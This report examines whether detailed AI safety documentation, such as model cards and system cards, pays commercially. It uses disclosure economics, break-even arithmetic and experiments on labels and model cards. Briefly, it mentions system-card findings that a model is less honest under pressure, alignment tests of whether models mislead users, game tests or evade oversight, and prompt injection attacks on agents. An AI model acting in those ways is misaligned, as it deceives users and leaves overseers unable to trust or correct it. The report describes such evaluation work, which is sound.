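# Whether Customers, Governments and Insurers Reward Detailed AI Safety Documentation

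## What safety documentation is and why it is said to pay

Safety documentation is what an AI developer publishes, or shares privately, about a model's risks, tests, safeguards and limits. It can be a paragraph on a download page or a report as long as a book. Developers mostly write it themselves. People who want them to write more of it often make a commercial argument as well as an ethical one. They say a thorough document pays for itself because customers, governments, insurers, job candidates and regulators all treat the developer better. This is a claim about how people behave when money and contracts are at stake, so evidence can support or weaken it.

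### The documents

A model card is a short, structured document that describes what a model is for, how its developer tested it and where it fails. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed the format in 2018. Hugging Face, a large site for sharing openly released models, later built it into its model pages.

A system card is the longer report on safety tests and safeguards that frontier developers, the companies building the most capable models, publish with a new model. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the reasoning that risk arises where data, model and product meet, so a description of the model alone will miss it. Companies use these names inconsistently, though. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their frontier models, while Meta has used the term for 22 documents that explain to ordinary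 users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. Microsoft calls its nearest equivalent a Transparency Note, and Google mostly keeps to "model card".

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The framework applies to successive models, and the developer reports how each one fared against it in a system card. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most such efforts were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some of the practices by law.

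Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is a current example of the long format. Both names refer to the same model. Fable is the public version, and Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity for vetted users. The card is 212 pages long, of which about 20 are summary, contents, introduction and appendix.

| Part of the card | Pages | What Anthropic reports there | Who could use it |
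|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic's safety framework) | 31 | Whether the model could help make chemical or biological weapons, or automate AI research | Regulators, government safety institutes |
| Cyber | 14 | How well it finds and exploits software flaws, and how well the safeguards hold | Security teams, insurers |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, self-harm, political bias | Companies that put the model in front of the public |
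| Agentic safety | 13 | Misuse of the model as an agent, and attacks on agents | Corporate security reviewers |
| Alignment | 49 | Whether it misleads users, games its tests or evades oversight | Safety researchers, including possible recruits |
| Model welfare | 27 | The model's apparent attitudes to its own situation | Researchers |
| Capabilities | 40 | Scores in coding, science, office work and other fields | Anyone comparing products |

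The documentation is very detailed, and some of it is unflattering. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and mishandles single harmful requests somewhat more often. The company also raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It ran most of the evaluations itself, and outside testers ran some. The appendix even lists the websites that Anthropic blocked during one benchmark.

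Few readers need all of this. A company that wants to let the model read its email would care most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will process. Anthropic gives that nine pages. The June card for the preceding models was longer, at 319 pages, and a reviewer on the forum LessWrong skimmed whatever had not changed much (*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). A long card can also lack the fact a reader wants. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found plenty of data on biological risk in the next card, in November, but no clear account of what result would have pushed the model over Anthropic's next threshold. Knowing that result might matter more to a regulator than most of the tables.

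### The claim that thoroughness pays

Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who work at the business software company Red Hat, come close to claiming outright that detailed documentation is rewarded. They say a developer that gives full details of its data is "building trust through self-reporting breadth and depth of its dataset". They argue that documentation helps adopters manage risk. An adopter who reads where the system is weak can estimate how likely and how harmful a failure would be, then add a filter or a human check at that point. Published test results also set realistic expectations of reliability. Both make the adopter more willing to rely on the product. They expect procurement, legal and governance staff, as well as engineers, to want this information.

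Policy writers make a broader version of the argument. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) holds that greater transparency "can advance accountability, competition, and public trust". These benefits go to the public, so a developer could bear the whole cost of producing them and see none of the return. The report also wants transparency to begin with requirements on industry, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the market already pays for it. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) likewise treats transparency as the foundation of trust, and the organisation observes that disclosure is increasingly private. This complicates the commercial argument for public documentation, because a customer who rewards a file received in confidence is not rewarding what the developer published.

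The usual argument is that five groups would reward a company that has earned their trust. Corporate buyers would sign sooner or pay more, because a detailed card provides much of the information they need for a security review, the check of a supplier's security, privacy and risk controls that comes before a contract. Governments would favour the better-documented bidder. Insurers would charge less to cover a risk they can estimate. Researchers with several job offers would choose the employer whose published tests suggest that it takes danger seriously. Regulators would be more lenient with a company that had already told them about its most serious problems.

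Detailed documentation also has drawbacks. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) note in *AI Transparency Atlas* that it needs dedicated staff to evaluate safety, track where data came from and manage versions. If the card is to come out with the model, the launch has to wait for the tests and the writing, and Mamirov and colleagues note that companies in a hurry often put the product first. Rivals can also read the card and may learn about training methods, data sources or design. Developers reduce this risk by leaving some details out. Anthropic's June card is long, but *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

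### What would count as a payoff

Measuring the payoff from safety documentation requires showing a change in sales, contracts, premiums, hiring or enforcement and tracing it to the document. The benefit must also exceed the costs, and whether it does depends on profit margins and delays as well as trust. Surveys in which managers say that transparency matters record their attitudes rather than their purchases.

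It is hard to trace a rise in sales to a system card because developers release the card and the product together. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, advertised a lower price, output up to 30% faster than that of the 5.1 models, and better coding and reasoning. If sales rose that week, the new system card would be an unlikely cause, and nobody could separate its effect from the effects of the other changes. A convincing test would hold the product fixed and vary the document, or use an event that changed what one group of companies disclosed but didn't affect a similar group.

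Customers and regulators may reward a developer for having safety documentation without rewarding detail. Suppose a hospital will consider only suppliers that provide a model card. A two-page card and a 212-page card would both get their suppliers onto the shortlist. The hospital would reward the extra 210 pages only if it then scored the longer document higher, paid more or signed sooner. Legal duties can work the same way. Anthropic maintains a compliance framework to meet its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meeting such a duty spares a developer a penalty, but a thinner document that also met it would do the same. Much of the evidence that people cite for the value of thoroughness concerns requirements of this sort.

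It is also easy to confuse the value of a document with the value of the safety work it describes. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, a summary from September 2026, reports that the company monitors all of the model's external tool use for misaligned behaviour, which takes significant computing power. A bank that chooses Astra for this reason is paying for the monitoring. The passage has some value because it told the bank about the monitoring, but without the monitoring it would be a false statement and a liability. Reputation makes it harder still to tell what customers are rewarding. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had come first in a semiannual safety ranking, and a customer who signs with Anthropic after reading that story may never have opened a system card.

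Good documentation can also lose a developer sales by disclosing a product's flaws. When Anthropic writes that its model is less honest under pressure, for example, a buyer may walk away. Conversely, a document can have all the expected headings and still report weak tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a format for reporting AI test results, includes a completeness score but cautions that it measures the reporting, not the rigour of the testing. The paper warns of "safetywashing", where developers present a high completeness score as proof of good evaluation.

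### How complete documentation is in 2026

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 2026 and found some kind of model card for 498 of them. Only 376 of the 500 (75.2%) had fields specific to safety, and 106 had an acceptable use policy, which states what users may not do with the model. Many of the safety passages were only disclaimers that the model "may generate harmful content", with no explanation of how anyone had tested this or what makes the safeguards fail.

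Chae and colleagues also checked whether more popular models have deeper documentation. They counted governance-related keywords in each model's card and compared the counts with downloads. Popularity accounted for less than 1% of the variation in depth (R² below 0.01). The developer's identity predicted depth better. Meta's and Google's cards used many of these keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models used few. Chae and colleagues conclude that demand is not driving documentation.

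This counts against the claim that thoroughness pays, but less than it seems to. Downloads are free, so the data include no purchases. A keyword count doesn't distinguish test results from boilerplate. And all 500 models were already successful, so the comparison can't show whether a good model card helped any of them succeed.

Stricter counting gives much lower figures. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers machine-readable inventories of what goes into a model, which researchers generated for models on Hugging Face. Technical limitations appeared in 16.74% of them and a safety-risk assessment in 9.76%. The gap between 75% and 10% probably comes partly from the different selection of models and partly from the difference between mentioning safety and assessing it. Model cards are hard to compare even where the information exists. Across their sample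 of cards, including 100 from Hugging Face, Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names, with 97 for usage information alone, so a buyer comparing two cards has to match the sections by hand.

Large developers' documentation scores depend heavily on who does the scoring. Mamirov and colleagues used language models to grade public documentation for 50 models and put xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic at around 80% complete, with most providers below 60%. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave xAI 14 points out of 100, joint last with Midjourney. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the marks to safety evaluation and critical risks, while the index covers corporate transparency much more widely and devotes 34 of its 100 indicators to data, computing power and other inputs. Any test of whether thorough documentation is rewarded therefore depends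 on the measure used, which can move a company from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

The average score on the index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Some of the drop reflects new indicators and newly included companies, but Wan and colleagues also found developers withholding facts they had once published. Five of the biggest developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but "lack incentives to be highly transparent", which is roughly what one would expect if the market required a minimum level of disclosure and did not reward more. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which is consistent with corporate buyers rewarding disclosure. Their scores could equally reflect the effort they put into their own reports,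 which affected scores a good deal. Amazon, which the index also classes as enterprise-focused, scored no higher than the middle group.

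## When disclosure should pay a seller, and how large the gain must be

Economists call it information asymmetry when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. In theory, good products lose value and may leave the market if buyers have no credible information, whereas nearly all sellers should disclose everything if they can prove their quality for free. AI safety documentation fits neither case exactly, because a developer can disclose a great deal about a model, but doing so costs money and customers can check only some of it.

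### The market for lemons

The classic example is the used-car market in Akerlof (1970), *The Market for "Lemons"*, "lemon" being an American word for a bad car. An owner learns over time whether a car is good, but a buyer can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars keep theirs too.

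This can go on until nobody trades at all. In Akerlof's example, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at 1.5 times that, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay 1. Lowering the price doesn't help, because more owners of better cars drop out and buyers always value the average car still on offer at three-quarters of the price.

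Akerlof also noticed that when buyers judge by average quality, the return on good quality goes mainly to the whole group of sellers. If corporate buyers think of AI models as a single risky category, a careful developer's safety work improves the reputation of the category, and its rivals share the benefit.

A good seller can stand apart through documentation, or through the guarantees, brand names, chains and licences that Akerlof lists. A brand reassures buyers partly because they can punish a disappointing product by not coming back. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, add that good independent reviews may be most useful to companies without a strong brand. By that reasoning, a little-known developer has more to gain from a thorough model card than Google does, although Google can more easily afford one. Licences and minimum quality standards keep out the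 worst products but don't separate the adequate from the excellent. A customer who requires a model card but never compares the contents is applying a minimum standard of this kind.

### Why sellers might disclose everything

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that the lemons problem disappears if sellers can prove their quality at no cost. Economists call the argument unraveling, because staying silent stops making sense for one seller after another, starting with the best.

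In a hypothetical market, five developers sell models worth $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000 a year to a customer. Customers know the range but not which model is which. Each developer can prove its model's value for free and cannot lie about it. Customers pay a silent developer the average value of all the silent models.

| Models still undisclosed | Price for a silent developer | Developers that now gain by disclosing |
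|---|---|---|
| $20,000 to $100,000 (all five) | $60,000 | The $80,000 and $100,000 developers |
| $20,000, $40,000, $60,000 | $40,000 | The $60,000 developer |
| $20,000, $40,000 | $30,000 | The $40,000 developer |
| $20,000 | $20,000 | None |

Every developer except the worst has a reason to disclose, so buyers can infer that a developer that stays silent is the worst. In the lecture notes *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, Autor (2004) calls this roughly the inverse of the lemons result. In the lemons case, bad cars lower the price of good ones because sellers can't prove quality, whereas here each seller that proves its quality lowers the price of those that haven't.

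The theory also gives a reason to disclose in detail. Grossman imagines a seller of sealed boxes of apples who may be vague but may not lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. A buyer who reasoned this way about AI would take "we tested the model extensively" to mean the least testing the phrase could honestly describe. A developer that had done more would gain by giving the number of tests, the methods and the results. Grossman's argument also holds for a monopolist, which he thought important because buyers know least about new products, which often have only one seller at first.

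Unraveling doesn't make sellers richer on average, though. In the table, the five developers receive $300,000 in total whether all are silent or all have disclosed. With disclosure, the two best gain $60,000 between them, and the two worst lose the same amount. Total sales would rise only if customers had been staying away for lack of information, as they do in the used-car case. The theory predicts that developers whose models are better than customers would otherwise assume will gain and those whose models are worse will lose, so it doesn't support telling every developer that documentation pays.

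### How AI safety reports depart from the theory

Some sellers may stay silent when disclosure costs money. Suppose that proving a model's value costs each of the five developers $25,000. The best one still discloses, because it keeps $75,000 after the cost, compared with $60,000 if it stays silent. The price for a silent developer's model then drops to $50,000, so the second-best discloses and keeps $55,000. That lowers the price for silent developers to $40,000. The middle developer would keep only $35,000 by disclosing, so it and the two below it stay silent. The second-best developer earns less than the $60,000 it would have received if nobody had disclosed, but more than the $50,000 it would get by staying silent after the best one discloses. Autor gives a similar example, in which buyers value paintings at 50% more than their owners do. If an appraisal costs $5,000, owners of paintings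 worth less than $10,000 to them don't get one, and those paintings never sell.

Disclosure also takes effort to read. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who might have to teach a patient four years of medicine to explain fully a contribution to the study of ulcers. A 212-page system card is less demanding, but a purchasing manager may need a specialist to interpret the cyber section. Milgrom studied a buyer who can absorb only a limited number of facts. The seller then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that whatever is missing is no better than the worst fact reported. More detail helps the seller only up to the amount the buyer can absorb. After that, a developer does better by choosing which results to put in the summary.

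Checking a seller's claims is harder still. In Grossman's examples, a buyer can count oranges or weigh a diamond and get a refund if the seller misstated the count or weight. Dranove and Jin treat a seller's own report as quality disclosure only if others can verify it independently, and otherwise as marketing. A system card is partly disclosure and partly marketing by that test, because any customer can rerun a public benchmark but can't repeat the developer's tests on an unreleased version of the model or check how it monitored its own staff's use. Using the model doesn't always show whether the claims were true, either. Dranove and Jin mention a car owner trying to work out why the brakes wore out early, and a company whose AI agent leaks a file may have just as much trouble deciding whether the model, the settings or an employee was at fault.

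Where quality is too expensive to verify, Grossman suggests a warranty against a failure that everyone can observe. A lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win but only $1,000 for a loss doesn't need to explain their entire career. Similarly, if a developer promised to cover losses from hijacked agents, customers wouldn't have to judge its nine pages on prompt injection. But Grossman assumes that buyers can't affect the chance of failure, and AI customers do affect it when they decide which files and accounts an agent may use. A developer offering full cover would therefore also pay for losses caused by customers' carelessness.

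Unraveling also requires buyers to assume the worst about silence, which is reasonable only if they know the seller is withholding information. Milgrom says his main result assumes a buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." With AI, a missing result may mean only that the developer never ran the test. The example changes if disclosure is free again and there are also five untested developers, whose models are worth $60,000 on average. If the developers of the $20,000 and $40,000 models stay silent, the seven undisclosed models are worth about $51,000 on average. Both developers therefore do better by staying silent than by disclosing, and no further unraveling occurs.

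Real people are also less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which many receivers were not sceptical enough of missing information unless they got repeated feedback. Buyers get such feedback from ordinary software faults but not from a rare, severe failure. Dranove and Jin likewise conclude that unraveling often fails to happen in practice. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), which tested the lemons idea in a laboratory market for AI systems, warns that developers can select what goes into a voluntary model card. The fall in transparency that Wan and colleagues recorded between 2024 and 2025 is consistent with these findings. Silence is easiest to notice when a company stops publishing something it used to publish, so if buyers reliably punished silence, large developers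 would have had good reason to keep publishing.

When buyers have different tastes, a seller may choose not to disclose information even if disclosure is free. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, studied products with several attributes that buyers value differently. For some mixes of buyers, a firm may prefer silence whether its product is good or bad. Buyers can also differ over safety results. A high refusal rate on hacking requests might reassure a school but put off a company that tests its own network's defences, so a developer selling to both may not want to advertise the number.

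The largest gap concerns harm to people outside the sale. In Grossman's model, quality means whatever gives the buyer satisfaction. A company that wants help with invoices gets no satisfaction from an AI model's refusal to help strangers make a biological weapon. The company might care about its reputation or the public good, but even with perfect information it has little commercial reason to pay more for that refusal. The same applies to the weapons tests and to much of the work on whether a model evades human oversight. Any reward for publishing the results would have to come mostly from governments, regulators or staff.

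### Who pays for a safer model

All this takes product quality as given, but a developer decides how much to spend on safety, and many of its customers are companies that build their own products on its model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a theoretical paper from October, examines how much one model provider would spend on safety if it sold to several competing firms. The running example is a group of travel agencies with AI chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers but, in the paper's basic model, the provider's does not.

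The provider moves first and chooses how much to invest in safety training. Each client then bargains with it separately over the fee for using the model. Next, each client decides how much extra safety training to do with its own data. Finally the clients compete by choosing how much to produce. Tsoy gives each client's cost per unit of output as:

cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

The amount of safety data is n for the provider and k for the client. The term a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b measures how much the remaining errors cost. The exponent β sets how quickly errors fall as data grows. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less relevant to a travel agency than the agency's own. Each extra unit of safety data helps less than the one before.

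The provider gains from safety only through fees. A safer model is worth more to a client, so the client can pay more for it. But the two sides split the gain from a deal, and the provider's bargaining power, φ, determines its share. By the time they negotiate, the provider has already spent its safety budget and can't get it back by walking away, so that cost doesn't affect the bargaining.

Suppose φ is one half, and another $1 million of safety training would save the clients a total of $1.5 million. Under a subscription fee, the provider would collect $750,000 of that and lose $250,000, so it doesn't do the training, even though the industry would gain $500,000. The clients would together be willing to make up the difference, but each one negotiates alone. When clients also do some training of their own, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider invests φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the amount that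 would maximise industry profit, which is a quarter of that amount when φ and ρ are both one half. Fees charged per token, the unit of text that a model processes, reduce the provider's incentive further because they also discourage use.

Tsoy concludes only that the provider *may* underinvest, because other factors encourage investment. One round of training serves every client, so the return grows with the number of clients. Clients also tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because each hopes to take business from the others. With enough clients, the provider may do so much training that the clients do none, and strong competition among them can then raise the provider's spending above the level that maximises the industry's profit.

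Tsoy models investment against ordinary errors, such as toxic answers and unqualified advice, which become predictably rarer as training data grows. The analysis excludes catastrophic risks and documentation, and it assumes that clients know how safe the AI model is when they negotiate. In a real market they don't, and a credible card could give them that information. If they couldn't find out, the fee couldn't depend on safety, and the provider would have no commercial reason to invest in it. But the same bargaining would probably limit the reward for the card, because the provider would pay its full cost and collect only part of what it saved clients in accidents and security reviews.

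### The break-even point

A developer comes out ahead from thorough documentation if:

gains from customers + governments + insurers + staff + regulators > (D × R) + P + L

D is the number of days the documentation delays a launch, and R is the extra revenue per day that the new model would have brought in. P is the cost of preparing the documents, and L is what the developer loses because rivals learn from them. Each term should be the difference between producing a thorough document and producing a thin one that also meets every legal and contractual requirement. If both would satisfy a government buyer, the contract adds nothing to the left side.

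D is easy to overstate. Only the extra days a release spends waiting for the document count toward it. If a company's safety framework requires three weeks of tests before release, those weeks don't count, because the company would spend them testing even if it published nothing. If the writers work while the tests run and finish at the same time, D is zero.

Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That is about $183 million a day over 92 days. The rest of this example is assumed. If a new model would raise revenue by 10%, each day of delay would cost about $18.3 million, and two weeks would cost about $256 million, or 1.5% of the quarter's revenue.

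| Delay caused by the document | Revenue added by the new model | Revenue lost | Share of quarterly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (written in parallel) | Any | $0 | 0% |
| 3 days | 10% | $55 million | 0.3% |
| 14 days | 5% | $128 million | 0.8% |
| 14 days | 10% | $256 million | 1.5% |
| 14 days | 25% | $639 million | 3.8% |
| 30 days | 10% | $548 million | 3.3% |
| 30 days | 25% | $1.37 billion | 8.2% |

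The percentages don't depend on Anthropic's size. The increase in sales needed to make up for a delay is roughly the new model's extra revenue, as a percentage, multiplied by the days of delay and divided by the number of days the document keeps attracting customers. A full quarter may be too long an estimate for that period. Anthropic released a successor 69 days after the date of its September system card. If the card stopped attracting customers then, a two-week delay would require a 2% increase in sales instead of 1.5%.

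The difference between revenue and profit matters more for some parts of the formula than others. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the quarter as 11%, so $256 million of lost sales would mean about $28 million of lost profit. The true loss is probably higher, because research and salary costs don't change with every sale. When the reward for documentation is also extra sales, the margin applies equally to the gain and the loss and cancels out, but it doesn't cancel for preparation costs. If 40 people worked on the documents for three months, at a full cost of $1 million per person per year, preparation would cost $10 million. At an 11% margin, Anthropic would need about $91 million of additional sales to cover that, or 0.5% of the quarter's revenue. A dollar saved on insurance or fines goes straight to profit, so it is worth about $9 of sales.

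Losses to rivals are the hardest cost to estimate. If a card helped a competitor match the new model a week sooner, and the 10% gain ended once it caught up, Anthropic would lose about $128 million in revenue. If the card also caused a two-week delay and cost $10 million to prepare, it would have to raise quarterly sales by about 2.8% to pay for itself. Without the delay or the help to rivals, 0.5% would be enough. A developer can therefore substantially reduce the required gain by starting to write early and leaving out training methods, while still giving customers the safety results.

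A delay has the same percentage cost for small developers as for large ones, but preparation costs don't shrink in proportion to sales. A $200,000 document would take 1.6% of quarterly revenue at a company earning $50 million a year, before any allowance for margin. Such a company might have a good product and still find it too expensive to prove that the product is good.

### Why most studies would miss a gain this small

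A 1.5% increase in sales is almost impossible to see in a company's accounts. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% over three months, or about 1.5% every four days. Mowshowitz considered that growth slow for the company and blamed data-retention problems with Fable, unpopular Opus models and strong competition from OpenAI. Any of these could hide a system card's effect on sales.

An experiment would need a very large sample to detect a small gain. Suppose 20% of prospective customers sign a contract after reading a thin document, and a thorough one raises that share to 20.3%, a relative increase of 1.5%. By the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting the effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm), a researcher would need about 280,000 prospective customers in each group. With 1,000 in each, the study could reliably detect only a rise from 20% to about 25% or more.

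A study that finds no effect of documentation on buying doesn't show that documentation is unprofitable unless the study was large enough to rule out a gain of one or two percent. An effect large enough for a typical experiment to detect would cover the costs in most rows of the table many times over, if it also held in real contracts.

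## Experiments and field studies on whether disclosure changes what people choose

In November 2022 an employee of Hugging Face wrote model cards for 42 models that had little or no documentation, and researchers compared the models' downloads before and after. The models didn't change, so the trial is a fairly direct test of the effect of documentation alone. Most of the other evidence comes from experiments in which people judge invented AI products, sometimes with real money at stake but more often by rating them on a scale. These studies find some large effects from short, trusted labels but provide very little evidence about long documents.

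### New model cards for 42 models

Models with documentation are downloaded far more often than those without, but the documentation may not be the cause. Of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022, 43% had a model card, and those models received 90.5% of all downloads, according to *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024). Among models with cards, the 100 most downloaded had cards averaging 521 words, against 191 for cards in general. But developers may take more trouble over models that are already popular, and a well-funded research group probably produces both better models and better cards.

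To get around this, Liang and colleagues looked for models among the 5,000 most downloaded that dated from 2021 or 2022 and had no card or one of at most 100 words. The Hugging Face employee, also an author of the paper, spent about 40 minutes on each new card, and the cards averaged 597 words. The team uploaded 26 of them in the week of 7 November and the other 16 a week later. For a control group, they randomly chose 92 models that met the same criteria and left their cards unchanged.

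The researchers compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. They divided each model's downloads by its own earlier average, so that a few very popular models wouldn't swamp the rest. Then they applied difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one over the same period:

effect of the cards = change for models with new cards − change for control models

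Subtracting the controls removes anything that affected both groups alike, such as growth in the site's traffic.

| Batch | Change with new cards (95% interval) | Change for controls (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 26 models, week of 7 November | +2.2% (−1.5 to 5.9) | +2.4% (0.5 to 4.4) |
| 16 models, week of 14 November | +29.0% (10.6 to 47.5) | No significant change |

The 29% rise is statistically significant (p = 0.01), but the larger batch shows no effect. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect, because people download fewer models over the holiday. This isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the control models were also online over the holiday.

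If the cards had worked equally well in both batches, a gap this wide would rarely arise by chance. Something else probably differed between the batches, perhaps the particular models in each. In a group of 16, four models that happened to double their downloads would raise the average change by 25 percentage points. The overall estimate also depends heavily on how one combines the batches. Counting all 42 models equally gives a rise of about 12%, while giving more weight to the more precise batch gives about 3%.

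The batch of 26 doesn't show that cards are worthless either, because its two intervals together are consistent with a difference between treated and control models of anywhere from about −4 to +4 percentage points. That range includes the 1.5% gain that would make up for a two-week delay in the earlier Anthropic example, as well as gains that would easily justify 40 minutes of somebody's time if the downloads were worth anything to the developer.

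Downloads may not show that customers reward safety documentation, since a free download isn't a sale or even proof that anyone used the model. The results also don't show which part of a model card mattered. Model cards usually include instructions for getting started, and those alone could account for the whole effect, because people who can't work out how to run a model may not download it, whatever they think of its safety.

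The trial also compared a card of ordinary length with almost nothing, so any gain came from having a card at all. It didn't test whether a developer with a 600-word card would gain by expanding it to 6,000 words, and the 600-word cards in the trial were general descriptions of the models, not safety reports. Liang and colleagues call for larger randomised studies. A site that hosts so many models could run one quite cheaply by comparing brief and detailed versions of the same card.

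### A laboratory market with good and bad AI

The lemons experiment by Erlei and colleagues shows more clearly how people use information about AI quality, though in a much more artificial setting. They recruited 330 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each person made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a picture showed skin cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could answer for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. They received £2.50 for taking part plus 10p for each correct answer, and they learned after every decision whether the answer was right.

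Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons only 15%. Depending on the condition, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others, given partial disclosure, also saw an accuracy score for each system. The score was an imperfect guide because a third of the lemons scored as high as the good systems, much as a real model might do well on a benchmark and badly on a customer's own data. Each of the six combinations of lemon count and disclosure level had 50 participants. Another 30 people, in the market with nine lemons, had full disclosure. They saw both accuracy and data quality, which together identified the good system with certainty.

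The accuracy score's worth depended on the experiment's settings. Based on earlier research, Erlei and colleagues assumed that people would get about 55% of the answers right on their own.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a randomly chosen system is right | Chance that a system with a high accuracy score is right | Extra correct answers per ten decisions when people saw the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
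| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

People used the scores sensibly when choosing between systems. When participants handed a decision to an AI system, the scores cut the odds of picking a lemon by about 90% in the market with three lemons, 60% with six and 55% with nine. But the scores made no detectable difference to how often people used AI. In the market with six lemons, participants used it for a little under half of all decisions whether or not they saw scores. This is the most striking result, because the scores made using AI a better choice than ignoring it, when without them it had been a worse one.

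Partial disclosure therefore moved business from bad suppliers to good ones without enlarging the market. Such a shift would benefit a developer with an unusually good product, but the industry as a whole would not gain business.

Under full disclosure, people delegated 57.7% of their decisions, even though they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time. Making the remaining decisions themselves cost each person about 147 coins in the experiment's currency, or roughly 49p. Erlei and colleagues mention overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons.

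The result was disappointing for users but excellent for the seller of the one good system in that market. Without any information, people used AI for only about a third of decisions and chose among the systems more or less at random, so the good system got about three decisions in every hundred. With full disclosure, it got more than fifty.

No real developer should expect a gain like that. The information was free, and everyone could rely on what it meant. It covered how often the system would earn the participant 10p, not harm to strangers. All suppliers charged the same fixed price, so the experiment can't show whether a good supplier could have charged more. The pool of systems also changed after every decision, so participants couldn't find a good supplier and stay with it, whereas a company that can try a model for a month before signing has less need of a label.

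"Full disclosure" also meant just two facts about each system, which is much closer to a nutrition label than to a system card. Erlei and colleagues recommend putting short cues where people make the decision instead of in separate documentation, and they favour standard templates that suppliers can't easily manipulate. They also note that safety and fairness are harder to quantify, so users might underestimate those risks even when everything is disclosed.

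### Certificates, and whether a longer one works better

Several teams have tested labels that certify an AI system as trustworthy. Of these studies, *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing whether people reward a label's detail or just its presence. In its experiment, 232 people imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. One group saw no label, another saw a simple certificate for trustworthy AI, and a third saw the same certificate with seven requirements for trustworthy AI listed on it. Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they trusted MyJob and whether they would use systems like it.

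| Label | Intention to use | Trust in competence | Trust in goodwill and integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple certificate | +2.21 | +2.06 | +1.53 |
| Certificate listing seven requirements | +2.46 | +2.63 | +1.97 |

The figures are gains in points over no label. The simple certificate raised intention to use 90% as much as the longer one did. In a direct comparison, the longer certificate earned significantly more trust of both kinds. De Almeida and colleagues report no such test for intention to use, where the difference was only a quarter of a point.

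Even the difference in trust is weak support for detailed documentation. The extra text listed the requirements that every certified system would have to meet, but gave no test results or other facts about MyJob. If people trust a system more because its label looks thorough, a developer can gain that trust with a good list of headings and no details about the system.

The gains in the table are also implausibly large for a small logo. The 232 participants were mostly young and living in Germany, and the researchers recruited them through social media and direct messages. A later experiment found a smaller gain with a better sample of 846 people, recruited to resemble the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Those who saw the longer certificate rated their intention to use the system at 4.04, compared with 3.40 for those who didn't. The difference of 0.64 points is about a quarter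 of the earlier figure, although the new design might have been expected to increase it, because this time everyone knew that such certificates existed and the uncertified systems came with a statement that they had none.

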